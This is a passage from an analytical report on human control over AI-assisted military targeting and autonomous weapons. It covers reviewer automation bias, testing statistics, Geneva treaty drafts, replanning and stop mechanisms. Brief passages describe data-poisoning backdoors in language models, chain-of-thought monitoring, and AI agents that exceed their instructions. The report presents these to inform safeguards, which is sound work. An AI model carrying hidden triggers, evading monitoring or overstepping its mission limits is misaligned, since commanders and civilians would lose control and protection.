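An inspector can't directly observe responsiveness to moral reasons. But the two conditions, and the philosophers' explanation of why being "in the loop" is not enough, suggest five things an inspector could check: information, time, understanding, authority to refuse, and a view of the target that doesn't come from the machine.

Suppose entry 14 on the list reads, "Two-storey building, north edge of town. Brigade command post. Confidence high."

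The officer can't judge that entry from its text alone. At a minimum, the officer would need the reports and images behind it, their dates, what is known about civilians nearby, and any contrary evidence. An inspector can open the same screen and check whether this information is there and whether the officer opened it.

Time is the easiest condition to measure, because software can log how long each entry stayed open, but the figure needs some interpretation. Two minutes may be plenty for a tank the officer has watched on video all morning and far too little for a building they have never heard of. The officer probably also pays less careful attention to the fortieth entry of a night shift than to the first.

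To understand the model, the officer needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes and when to expect them, but doesn't need to know how a neural network works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot can't evaluate the system in the last seconds before a crash, so the pilot has a duty to check it before take-off, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. With narrow software, a briefing might cover most of what matters, such as that a classifier confuses excavators with tanks and officers should look twice near building sites. A generative model that reads reports can fail in more varied ways. It might merge two villages with similar names, treat an old report as new, or drop the word "former" from "former command post". Officers will need examples of such failures, which someone must first find by testing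 the model.

Authority to refuse means that the officer can reject entry 14 without proving the model wrong. This depends more on the organisation than on the officer's character. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. Based on later reporting, they also think that early accounts of analysts having only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the choice of threshold mattered more than any analyst's haste. An inspector could check how often officers refuse entries and what happened to the careers of those who refused many.

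Generative models strain the last condition most. If one model summarises the intelligence, ranks the targets and answers the officer's questions about the ranking, the officer may see three outputs that agree but come from a single source. The officer, or somebody the officer can ask, must have access to information about the target that did not come through the model, such as the original image or the opinion an analyst formed before seeing the list.

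All five conditions could be met on paper while the officer still approves everything. The tracking condition suggests a direct test, which is whether the officer would have refused entry 14 if it had been a school. A headquarters could find out by planting entries it knows to be false, with staff ready to withdraw them before any order reaches a crew.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the larger experiments on how often people catch a machine's mistakes. The experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

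Respondents decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. Respondents answered first. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave a recommendation, and respondents could switch answers. The survey described this adviser either as an AI algorithm or as a human analyst, and either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

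When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a little more background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. The differences are larger than they look, because the advice was right or wrong at random and so should have contradicted a respondent only about half the time. A switching rate of 25% therefore means that respondents gave way in roughly half of the disagreements.

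Switching isn't necessarily automation bias, however, because someone who switches to a correct answer has used the machine well. The task was also very hard for ordinary people, who on average got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing loses little by deferring to a machine.

The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to case C because it tested future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, and only those where the advice came from the algorithm.

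| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The middle row is the most useful, because it covers only trials in which there was a mistake to follow, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but say that their design can't establish it. There are other candidates. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. They also scored 52% in practice, close to guessing, while the cadets scored 77%. (Practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis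 accounted for group, so skill can't easily be the whole explanation.)

The bottom row probably exaggerates how strongly both groups distrusted the machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included algorithm advice, so there should be about 524 easier trials with that advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice.

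Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, since evidence of testing is a good reason for trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. This should worry anyone who buys this kind of software, because officers who respond sensibly to claims about testing are well protected only if the claims are true.

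The experiment was more favourable to human judgement than case C. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, while an officer who receives a ranked list sees the model's answer first. The cadets also couldn't make errors of omission, such as failing to notice a threat that the machine never mentioned. The adviser in both studies was an imaginary algorithm that returned a verdict of friend or enemy without writing paragraphs to support it, so the results don't necessarily apply to a language model.

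In real operations, people have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Training officers to always distrust machines would therefore be a mistake.

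### How many errors get through

Human review can reduce targeting errors without eliminating them. In a hypothetical case, a model proposes 1,000 targets, and 50 of them (5%) aren't lawful targets. If reviewers catch 30% of these errors, they stop 15 strikes and approve the other 35.

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.30) = 35$$

The records would show a human approval for each of those 35. Even if the reviewers refused no good targets, review would only reduce the share of wrong targets from 5% of those proposed to about 3.6% of those approved.

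The catch rate presumably rises with the time reviewers spend, though the relation is unlikely to be fixed. The rates in this table are assumptions.

| Time per target | Total reviewing time | Assumed catch rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 10% | 45 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 30% | 35 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 60% | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 80% | 10 |

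Reviewing each target for thirty minutes instead of ten prevents ten more wrong strikes and takes 333 more hours, or about 33 hours for each strike prevented. Most of a working week seems a reasonable amount of work to avoid hitting one wrong building. The hours may also be easier to find than commanders suggest. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that once had more than two thousand support staff. A hundred of the people no longer needed, working eight-hour shifts, could give each of the 1,000 targets 48 minutes in a single day. A headquarters can choose whether to use the people it frees up to check targets or to propose more of them. If it proposes 10,000 targets, with the same error and catch rates, 350 wrong ones get through.

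A catch rate alone doesn't show that officers are exercising judgement. If 50 of 1,000 entries are wrong, an officer who rejects 30% at random will catch about 30% of the errors. That officer will reject about 15 wrong targets and 285 good ones, and about 5% of the approved targets will still be wrong. So when a headquarters plants false entries, it has to compare how often officers reject those with how often they reject genuine ones. If the two rates are the same, the officers aren't distinguishing false entries from genuine ones.

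A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 30% of errors, 24 or 25 out of 50 would get past both. If both rely on the same model-written summary, the second may miss the same errors as the first, leaving about 35.

Earlier research suggests that a more accurate model also makes reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better model could therefore lead to more wrong approvals, but only if the improvement is small. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, wrong approvals increase only if the share of errors that reviewers catch drops from 30% to below 12.5%. If the error rate falls to 3%, the model makes 30 errors per 1,000 cases, so even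 reviewers who catch none of them approve fewer errors than the 35 they approved before.

That holds for a fixed list of 1,000 entries. It also leaves out harm to nearby civilians, which can make a strike unlawful even when the target is lawful.

### Explanations and written reasoning

A generative model can attach a paragraph of reasons to every entry, which a classifier can't. These reasons may not make the entry easier to check, because, as Kahn and colleagues note, the errors of current AI tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. A reviewer who would recheck a garbled report probably won't recheck a well-written one. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a language model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author, an error that a reader would discover only by looking for the article.

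According to the research that Kahn and colleagues summarise, designs that push users to engage critically and verify outputs for themselves work best against automation bias. But explanations that are simplistic, or that take a lot of mental effort to follow, can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

An explanation improves checking if it contains claims that the officer can test and has time to test. Otherwise, fluent writing is more likely to raise trust than accuracy. One explanation for entry 14 might read, "The pattern of vehicle movement and radio activity is consistent with a brigade-level command post." This sounds professional, but the officer can only choose whether to believe it. A less impressive but much more useful explanation would be, "Three trucks with antennas in the image from 06:10 on Tuesday. One intercept mentions 'the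 commander's house' without giving a street. No image since Tuesday." The officer can open the image and count the trucks, and can see that the intercept might refer to another house.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reviewer could read these as well as the final entry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers who favour monitoring these steps, calls the method promising for detecting an AI system's intent to misbehave, but imperfect, because some misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and possibly fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

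That research mostly concerns models that act against their instructions. The officer in case C has a more ordinary worry, that the model has made a mistake. Its written reasoning can help there if the officer uses it only to find reasons to refuse, and not as evidence for approving. Suppose the steps include the line, "No reports since January; assume the building is still in military use." That is an excellent reason to stop, whether or not the assumption influenced the answer. If the steps contain nothing alarming, the officer has learned very little, because the model may have relied on something it never wrote down.

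Reading a page of reasoning for each of 1,000 targets adds many hours, and an officer with two minutes per entry would usually do better to open the original image.

### A model that can answer questions

There is a good case that generative models could make human approval more of a real decision than it was with older software. When a program like Lavender gives a person a score of 87, an analyst can accept or reject the number but can't ask the program questions. With a language model, an officer can ask when anyone last saw soldiers in the building, which reports disagree, and what would have to be true for the building to be a school. The officer can do this in ordinary language during a shift, without waiting for a data specialist. This fits the duty that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place on designers to enable users to find out whether a system lets them do what they ought to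 do.

Questioning the model gives the officer a quick way to reach independent evidence if each claim links to the original report or image. If the model answers from its own summary, the officer gets no independent evidence, though the fluent answers can still be convincing.

A model could also flag the entries it is least certain about, so that reviewers spend more time where errors are likely. Suppose reviewers again have 2,000 minutes for the 1,000 targets, and the model flags 100 entries. They spend 11 minutes on each flagged entry and one minute on each of the others. Assume they catch 60% of the errors in the longer checks and 20% in the shorter ones. If the flagged entries contain 30 of the 50 errors, the reviewers catch 22 errors in all and approve 28 wrong targets, compared with 35 if they had given every entry two minutes.

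If the flags are unrelated to where the errors are, the flagged entries contain about 5 of the 50 errors. The reviewers then catch only 12, and 38 wrong targets get through, which is worse than having no flags. The entry for building 14 read "confidence high", and an officer can't tell from that which of these situations applies. A headquarters could find out by reviewing a random sample of unflagged entries for the full eleven minutes each and counting the errors.

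## Whether the effects can be foreseen and limited

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot check its targets beforehand, as an officer can with a list of proposed targets, because the weapon finds them after launch. The commander's control consists of knowing what the weapon might do and confining it to places and times where that would be acceptable.

### What a commander has to know before launch

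A commander can foresee a weapon's effects without predicting each strike. A commander who launches a Harpy doesn't know which radar it will hit, if any, but does know its signal library, its search area, how long its fuel lasts and that it carries one warhead. The worst case is a single explosion at something that emits a listed signal, inside that area, before the fuel runs out. The commander can compare that with a map of hospitals before deciding whether to launch.

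The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS in Geneva would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. According to the ICRC, this provision puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a state that rejected the draft would still be bound by that ban.

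Foreseeing effects and limiting them are separate requirements, but meeting one can partly make up for falling short on the other. A navy could use a vision-language model it understands poorly to target warships for one hour, in a stretch of ocean it had watched all day and found empty of civilian traffic. Even if the model misidentified a target, there would be little else there to hit. Over a town, the same model with the same error rate could kill many people. Whether a generative model's effects are foreseeable therefore depends on where and for how long it is used, as well as on the model.

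Limits on area and time help less when a target's status can change after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily but that returns to civilian use before the strike. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status doesn't change in this way.

Even with a sound forecast, the attacker still has a legal duty to verify the specific object under attack. The Red Cross's 1958 draft rules, which the Lieber Institute cites, had two separate requirements. An objective had to belong to a category of recognised military importance, and the attacker had to have "duly identified" it. The commander can determine the category before launch, but can only forecast how well the weapon will identify the object, and that forecast depends on testing.

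### From the December draft to the adopted text

The prohibition on unforeseeable effects remained in the text throughout the negotiations and changed less than other provisions. It was paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft. According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before adoption Turkey still listed that paragraph among those that state what parties "must" do.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July to September 2026 |
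|---|---|---|
| Effects in attack | No use if they cannot be anticipated and limited | Kept as paragraph 32 |
| Mission parameters | The system must not be able to modify them "significantly" without human intervention | Became paragraph 36(d); on 3 September the chair adopted the term "material" throughout |
| Predictability | Not named as a requirement | July draft adds predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
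| Making and acquiring | States "shall refrain" from making or acquiring systems that they cannot use lawfully | Chair deletes the paragraph on 3 September |

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the word "significantly" was a concern at an online consultation in January, as were AI systems that change continuously. In September, the chair said that terms such as "substantially" held "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations transcript. "Material" is only a modest improvement, but lawyers know the word from other fields, where a material fact is one that could have affected someone's decision. On that reading, a weapon materially changes its parameters if the commander might not have launched it had they known about the change.

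Delegations also contested the new language on predictability. The chair acknowledged that some did not regard certain terms in the testing provisions as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and added clarification in response. In the same revision, the chair replaced a duty to ensure that people understand something about the system with a duty to ensure that it *can* be understood. This was a real concession, because providing a manual would satisfy the new duty even if nobody read it.

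The deleted paragraph matters for generative models because it would have applied before anyone used the weapon. It was removed because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language and the chair thought "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Under the remaining elements, a state can buy thousands of weapons whose effects it can't yet foresee and put off the problem until a war, when testing is harder.

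### Why generative models are harder to test

The Harpy's receiver measures a few properties of each signal, and testers can step through the possible values. An image classifier accepts any picture, so its possible inputs are much harder to test, but its output is limited to a score for each label on its list. A generative model accepts any sentence along with any picture. Combining twenty target descriptions, twenty places and ten restrictions gives 4,000 different orders, and each order can be worded in several ways.

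People phrase the same order in different ways, and testers have to find out whether the model responds to them consistently. For example, a soldier would take "Don't hit vehicles near the school" and "hit the vehicles unless they're by the school" to mean the same thing. Testers also have to try orders that are clipped because the crew is tired, given in a second language, or distorted by a bad radio. Vision-language models can also read text in images, so words that an enemy paints on a roof become part of the input.

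A generative model can also make an open-ended range of errors. A table of the labels a classifier confuses with each other may fit on a page, but a generative model can report a second vehicle that isn't there or invent a date for an undated image. Researchers call this hallucination, and Boulanin notes that they lack robust methods for estimating how likely it is. Engineers can prevent some nonsensical output by making the model fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing prose, but the form can still contain valid coordinates for the wrong building.

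A test result applies only to the version tested, and a supplier's new version may behave differently in ways not described in the release notes. Testers also rarely know what data the supplier trained the model on. If that data included public drone footage from Ukraine, and the testers use clips from the same footage, the model will score higher than it would on new scenes.

Generative AI has made the easy parts of testing easier. A language model can produce thousands of paraphrased orders for a test in minutes, and testers can run a planning model in simulation without a firing range. Determining the right answer for many realistic scenes still takes a lot of work.

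### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon strikes the wrong kind of object with probability *p* each time, and testers run *n* independent trials without a single failure. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

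To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

The rule limits what can be concluded from small demonstrations. In the video-game tests by Barkley and colleagues, for example, some models achieved perfect scores on 15 false alarms and five command scenarios.

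| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 (the command scenarios) | 45% |
| 15 (the false alarms) | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The experiment was meant to show that the approach could work at all, so "all 15" does not measure how safe it is.

Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a force that makes 1,000 attacks has a 63% chance of at least one wrong strike.

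The 3,000 trials also cover only one set of conditions. A programme that tests three kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with and without smoke, and with and without jamming, has 24 sets and needs 72,000 trials. At the speed of Barkley's models, a single laptop could process 72,000 images in two to eleven days. Finding 72,000 independent scenes is harder, because a thousand frames from one clip mostly show the same tank. For the same reason, Ukraine's 5 million annotated frames amount to far fewer than 5 million trials.

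Testers could instead run 3,000 trials on a realistic mixture of conditions. This gives a valid bound on the average failure rate, but it can hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. Suppose market days make up 1% of the mixture, and the model fails 5% of the time on them and never otherwise. The test will contain about 30 market scenes, and the model has roughly a one in five chance of handling them all correctly. The claim "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000" would be true on average but false for market days.

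An enemy makes this worse by looking for the bad case and creating it on purpose. The calculation assumes that scenes in war come from the same mixture as scenes in the test, and an enemy has good reason to change that mixture.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps an agent carries out. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). To reach 99% for the whole chain, each step needs to work about 99.9% of the time. Real steps are not independent. A later step may catch an earlier mistake or build on it, as when an agent misreads which bridge the commander meant and then plans the other nine steps correctly for the wrong bridge. Testing each component separately can't show which happens, so testers have to run the whole chain.

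Many of those failures would be harmless because the drone would return without attacking. The legal concern is strikes on the wrong targets. Engineers can make these less frequent without making the model more reliable, by designing the system to call off the attack if there is doubt or disagreement at any step.

### What recent tests have found

Public tests of current models rarely involve weapons. The closest evidence comes from war games, robots and small laboratory systems such as Barkley's, and each covers a different part of the problem.

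In an early war-game study published in 2024 by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, all five language models tested escalated in simulated conflicts, in patterns that were difficult to predict. Those models are now outdated, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much stronger ones in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in.

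The headline figure is poor evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, because Payne built the games around nuclear escalation and the models faced no real consequences. A more relevant result is that GPT-5.2 looked restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became far more aggressive when there was a deadline. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have confidently made the wrong prediction about its behaviour under a deadline, and military orders very often come with deadlines.

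Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench*, from October 2025, had language models control a household robot on office errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people operating the robot completed 95%. Low-level software handled the driving, so the models mostly failed at planning, spatial reasoning and dealing with people. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably score higher on the same test today. A commander would need to know the completion rate for the model version on the drone, measured where the drone will fly.

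### Mitigate, prohibit or insulate

Specialists who agree that generative models are unreliable draw different conclusions about weapons. Three of them stand for quite different policies.

Boulanin argues that generative AI creates no fundamentally new risks in weapons and mostly worsens those that diplomats have discussed for years. The argument uses three conditions from earlier SIPRI research. A state can respect humanitarian law with an autonomous weapon only if people can reliably foresee whether its effects would break that law, operate it in line with the law, and trace its actions to a responsible person. Generative models make all three conditions harder to meet, because even their developers often can't explain their behaviour and no test covers every situation. But the same applies to any weapon that relies on machine learning for critical functions.

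Boulanin then considers how to respond to the risk, and rules out accepting it. Halting development to avoid it might be reasonable, but the United States, China and Russia would refuse, and even if they agreed, they wouldn't trust each other to comply. The remaining option is to reduce the risk with measures already under discussion in Geneva, such as testing, limits on targets and area, and legal review. Boulanin adds two measures specific to AI: a well-defined use case with thorough testing for that use, and a repeatable validation process for every significant update.

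The thesis holds up well for the harms but is less convincing for the safeguards. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a military vehicle kills the passengers whether a classifier or a language model made the mistake. However, Boulanin warns that an adaptive weapon might develop subgoals its commander never intended, which a Harpy can't do. Although people may have discussed that possibility for decades, nobody had to write a test for it.

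Armed forces want generative models partly because they might cope with situations that nobody foresaw. Testers need a well-defined use case to know what to test, but defining one excludes most of those situations. An army can thoroughly test a model for a narrow job, but a model that improvises will always do things that its tests didn't cover.

Cummings (2025) argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that government agencies and non-governmental organisations should prohibit the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether the model is on the weapon or elsewhere. The moratorium would last until hallucinations can be "successfully modeled and predicted". Cummings considers generative AI inherently unreliable and unsuitable for any use in which people could die.

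Cummings can consistently call generative AI inherently unreliable and set a condition for permitting it, because a weapon can be both unreliable and predictable. Artillery shells scatter, but firing tables show how widely they scatter at each range, so a commander can keep them a suitable distance from a village. Nobody has such a table for a language model's fabrications. On this reading, Cummings asks for roughly what the Geneva rule on anticipated effects already requires, and judges that generative models currently fail to meet it.

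The standard is too strict if "predicted" means knowing beforehand which inputs will cause a hallucination. Nobody can do that for an image classifier either. A weaker reading requires knowing only how often and how badly the model fails in given conditions. Then 3,000 trials without a failure in the right conditions would count as evidence, and the ban could end for one task while continuing for others.

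Case A raises a harder objection to Cummings's rule. Suppose a munition's old classifier picks a wrong target 5% of the time, and a vision-language model working from the same list does so 1% of the time in the same test. The rule would keep the worse system in service. A defender could answer that a single percentage doesn't capture the kinds of error each system makes. The classifier's errors are familiar and clustered (mostly excavators), while the new model's rare errors might be strange and severe. That reply is fair if the test was small, but it weakens as the new model passes tests under more conditions.

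Boulanin's point about great-power politics is a stronger objection to a treaty than to Cummings's position, because one government can stop buying such weapons without waiting for the others, much as its armed forces already reject ammunition that fails inspection. It might lose an advantage by doing so, but that depends on how well the models work, which is disputed.

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker are concerned more with where the models come from than with accidental errors. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that the debate on dangerous uses of AI has concentrated on biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use it. Commercial models are trained on enormous amounts of public and personal data, and no reliable method prevents the personal data from contributing to military surveillance and target selection.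 Adversaries can use the same widely available models, and putting the models into military systems gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. They conclude that military systems and personal data may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

The security argument has become stronger since they made it. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant. But the result undermines random testing, because if the trigger is a rare phrase, none of the 3,000 test orders will contain it and the model will pass.

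Training a model only on military data to insulate it from poisoning has serious drawbacks, however. Boulanin points out that the people who label such data need security clearances and often military expertise, and that armed forces can't send the work to a large pool of remote workers as commercial laboratories do. The resulting model would probably lack most of the general knowledge that makes generative models attractive. Narrow classifiers can also be poisoned, but their owners at least know what is in the training set and can inspect it.

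These positions address different problems, and a force could adopt parts of all three. Testing a narrow task thoroughly, as Boulanin recommends, is the only way to get the failure rates that Cummings demands. Neither the testing nor the failure rates would protect against a hidden trigger. To do that, the force needs control over the training data or a safeguard that works even when the model acts against the force's interests.

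### Replanning in flight

How the Geneva elements apply depends on whether a model that makes a new plan during a mission is changing the "mission parameters", a term the December 2025 draft doesn't define. If the parameters are the limits the draft asks for (target types, duration, area and number of engagements), the answers for the drones in case B are fairly clear.

| What the drones do in flight | Does a parameter change? |
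|---|---|
| Fly around a storm, inside the area | No |
| Switch from one tank to another, both on the list | No |
| Follow a tank 3 km beyond the area | Yes, the area |
| Search for another hour after the time limit | Yes, the duration |
| Add fuel trucks to the list | Yes, the types of target |
| Attack an air-defence gun that is firing at them | Yes, if the gun is not on the list |

The draft puts the word "including" before "through real-time machine learning", so learning is one example of a forbidden change and not a condition for it. The prohibition can therefore cover a language model that changes its written plan during a mission, even though its weights normally stay fixed.

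The air-defence gun is the difficult case. Turkey read paragraph 36(d) to mean that a weapon may act autonomously within previously authorised parameters, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection is not if it means that a drone may attack whatever it classifies as a threat to itself, because people would then have authorised a kind of behaviour without naming a type of target.

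Turkey's reading also exposes a weakness in the provision. The wider the original parameters, the less any new plan counts as modifying them. If a commander authorises the drones to attack "anything that helps the enemy reach the bridge", the drones can add fuel trucks, repair crews and a footbridge upstream to their targets without changing a parameter. The rule on mission parameters can't prevent this, but the prohibition on effects that people can't anticipate and limit can, because nobody could assess such an order before launch. Lawyers therefore have to apply both provisions, since checking only the second drone plan against the first will miss the problem.

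Someone also has to decide whether a change is material. If the model decides, the provision protects nobody. Developers have documented cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions in ordinary software work, so a limit that exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions is a weak one. Ordinary code outside the model can do better for three of the four parameters. It can reject any command that takes a drone over a boundary, keep a clock and count weapon releases. Engineers can examine this code and test it separately, and it works the same way however badly the model behaves. (Jamming of satellite navigation weakens the boundary, since the code has to know where the drone is.)

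Code can't enforce the fourth parameter by itself, because deciding whether something is a tank requires another recognition system. One option is to add a narrow classifier to the drone and let it fire only when the classifier and the generative model agree. The classifier would reject fuel trucks because it has no label for them. It would also reject some valid targets, and the drones would lose some of the flexibility the generative model was supposed to provide.

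### Stopping a weapon after launch

The December draft asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carry a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with no radio link can comply with a timer that shuts it down. The timer limits the total damage but doesn't let anyone prevent a particular mistake.

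Whether an operator can prevent a mistaken strike depends largely on how much time they have. A drone at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres each second, so if its plan changes 300 metres from a target, the operator has just under 11 seconds. If the operator is watching six drones, checking each feed for ten seconds in turn, and needs five seconds to understand the problem and press the button, they must already be looking at the right feed or reach it within about six seconds. That happens roughly one time in four. The operator must also notice that something is wrong, and human reviewers miss many errors even when they have far longer.

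Designers can gain more by changing when operators intervene than by making them faster, which won't help much. If software alerts the operator whenever the plan changes, the operator doesn't have to rotate through the feeds. If the drone must circle until it gets an answer, and breaks off when none comes, the operator has minutes instead of seconds to respond. The American directive similarly requires designers to build weapons that complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else end it or seek further input from the operator.

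Jamming defeats most of these arrangements because a stop command can't reach a drone that has lost its link. Engineers can instead make the drone stop unless it keeps receiving a permission signal. But an enemy could then protect its tanks by jamming that signal, and armed forces want autonomous drones largely because they keep working under jamming. No design fully provides both a reliable stop and resistance to jamming, so a force can only choose how long its drones may continue without contact and keep the other limits tight for that period.

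When a weapon uses a generative model, the stop command should bypass the model and go directly to the flight controls or the weapon's release mechanism. If the command goes through the model, the model has to interpret it like any other message and might process "stop" as "stop circling".

### Legal review after an update

One legal review of a gun or missile under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I may suffice for decades. The review is usually part of procurement, according to the notice for a SIPRI briefing listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). But a generative model can change many times after it is bought.

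The December draft from the GGE on LAWS recommended a new review only for modifications with a "significant impact". In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete "significant". The campaigners had a practical point. Engineers can often tell beforehand that a change to a classifier will affect only, say, how it handles glare. But an update meant to improve a generative model's Arabic might also alter how it treats uncertain images, and nobody can tell whether the impact is significant without measuring it.

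Deleting the word would mean that every small correction required legal review. Testing updates first would bring the two positions closer together. Every update would go through a fixed set of tests and some new scenes, with a full legal review if the results changed by more than an agreed margin. Boulanin's repeatable validation process is similar.

Detecting that a new version performs worse than the old one can also take many trials. If the old version fails once in every 1,000 attempts and the new one fails twice, testers need about 23,500 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They can reduce this burden by running both versions on the same scenes and concentrating on the cases where the two disagree. But a force that retests with a few hundred scenes will detect only large increases in the failure rate.

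American policy already requires testing after changes. The text annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, covers the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. However, some of the testing methods suit older software better. The original 2012 directive told testers to check whether a software change had created new operating states or changed which states can follow which. An engineer can diagram these states for a Harpy, which searches, compares, dives or keeps circling. Nobody can do this for the inside of a language model, but engineers can do it for the code around the model, which is another reason to put the important limits in that code.

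A changed instruction, a new tool or new documents in the model's database can alter its behaviour as much as new weights can. If a commander can rewrite a target profile minutes before launch, it becomes harder to distinguish modifying a weapon from using it. Lawyers can't review every order, but they could review a range of orders, such as attacks on armoured vehicles outside towns for up to an hour, and record which wordings and conditions the testers covered. An order within that range would count as use of the weapon, and one outside it would need a new review.

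When weapons are part of a network, it can be unclear what to review. Sari observes in EJIL:Talk! that when sensors, analysis programs and weapons are loosely connected, the part that finds a target today may not be the part that finds one tomorrow. The combination that makes up the weapon therefore changes, and people may not be able to determine it beforehand. Sari adds that equipment that is not itself a weapon might come under Article 36 because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. In case D, a routine update to the agent that reads drone video could therefore count as modifying a weapon.

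States will also apply these reviews unevenly. The chair softened the wording in September to allow for different national obligations, and Turkey, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, put on record that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. War adds pressure to skip them. Boulanin notes that Ukraine has taken a relaxed approach to certifying systems since the invasion so that start-ups can field new AI quickly. Ukraine has good reason to hurry, because a drone that can't cope with current jamming is useless, and a six-month review may lead to more deaths than it prevents. A force in that position can still keep the previous version on hand, use the new one first in places with few civilians, and widen its use as more trials pass without problems.

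## How a model's developer affects military control

An armed force can test every update to a generative model, but a private company usually writes the updates. That company has also trained the model to carry out some requests and refuse others before the military starts using it. It may restrict how customers use the model, and it sometimes keeps the technical ability to monitor or change the model after delivery.

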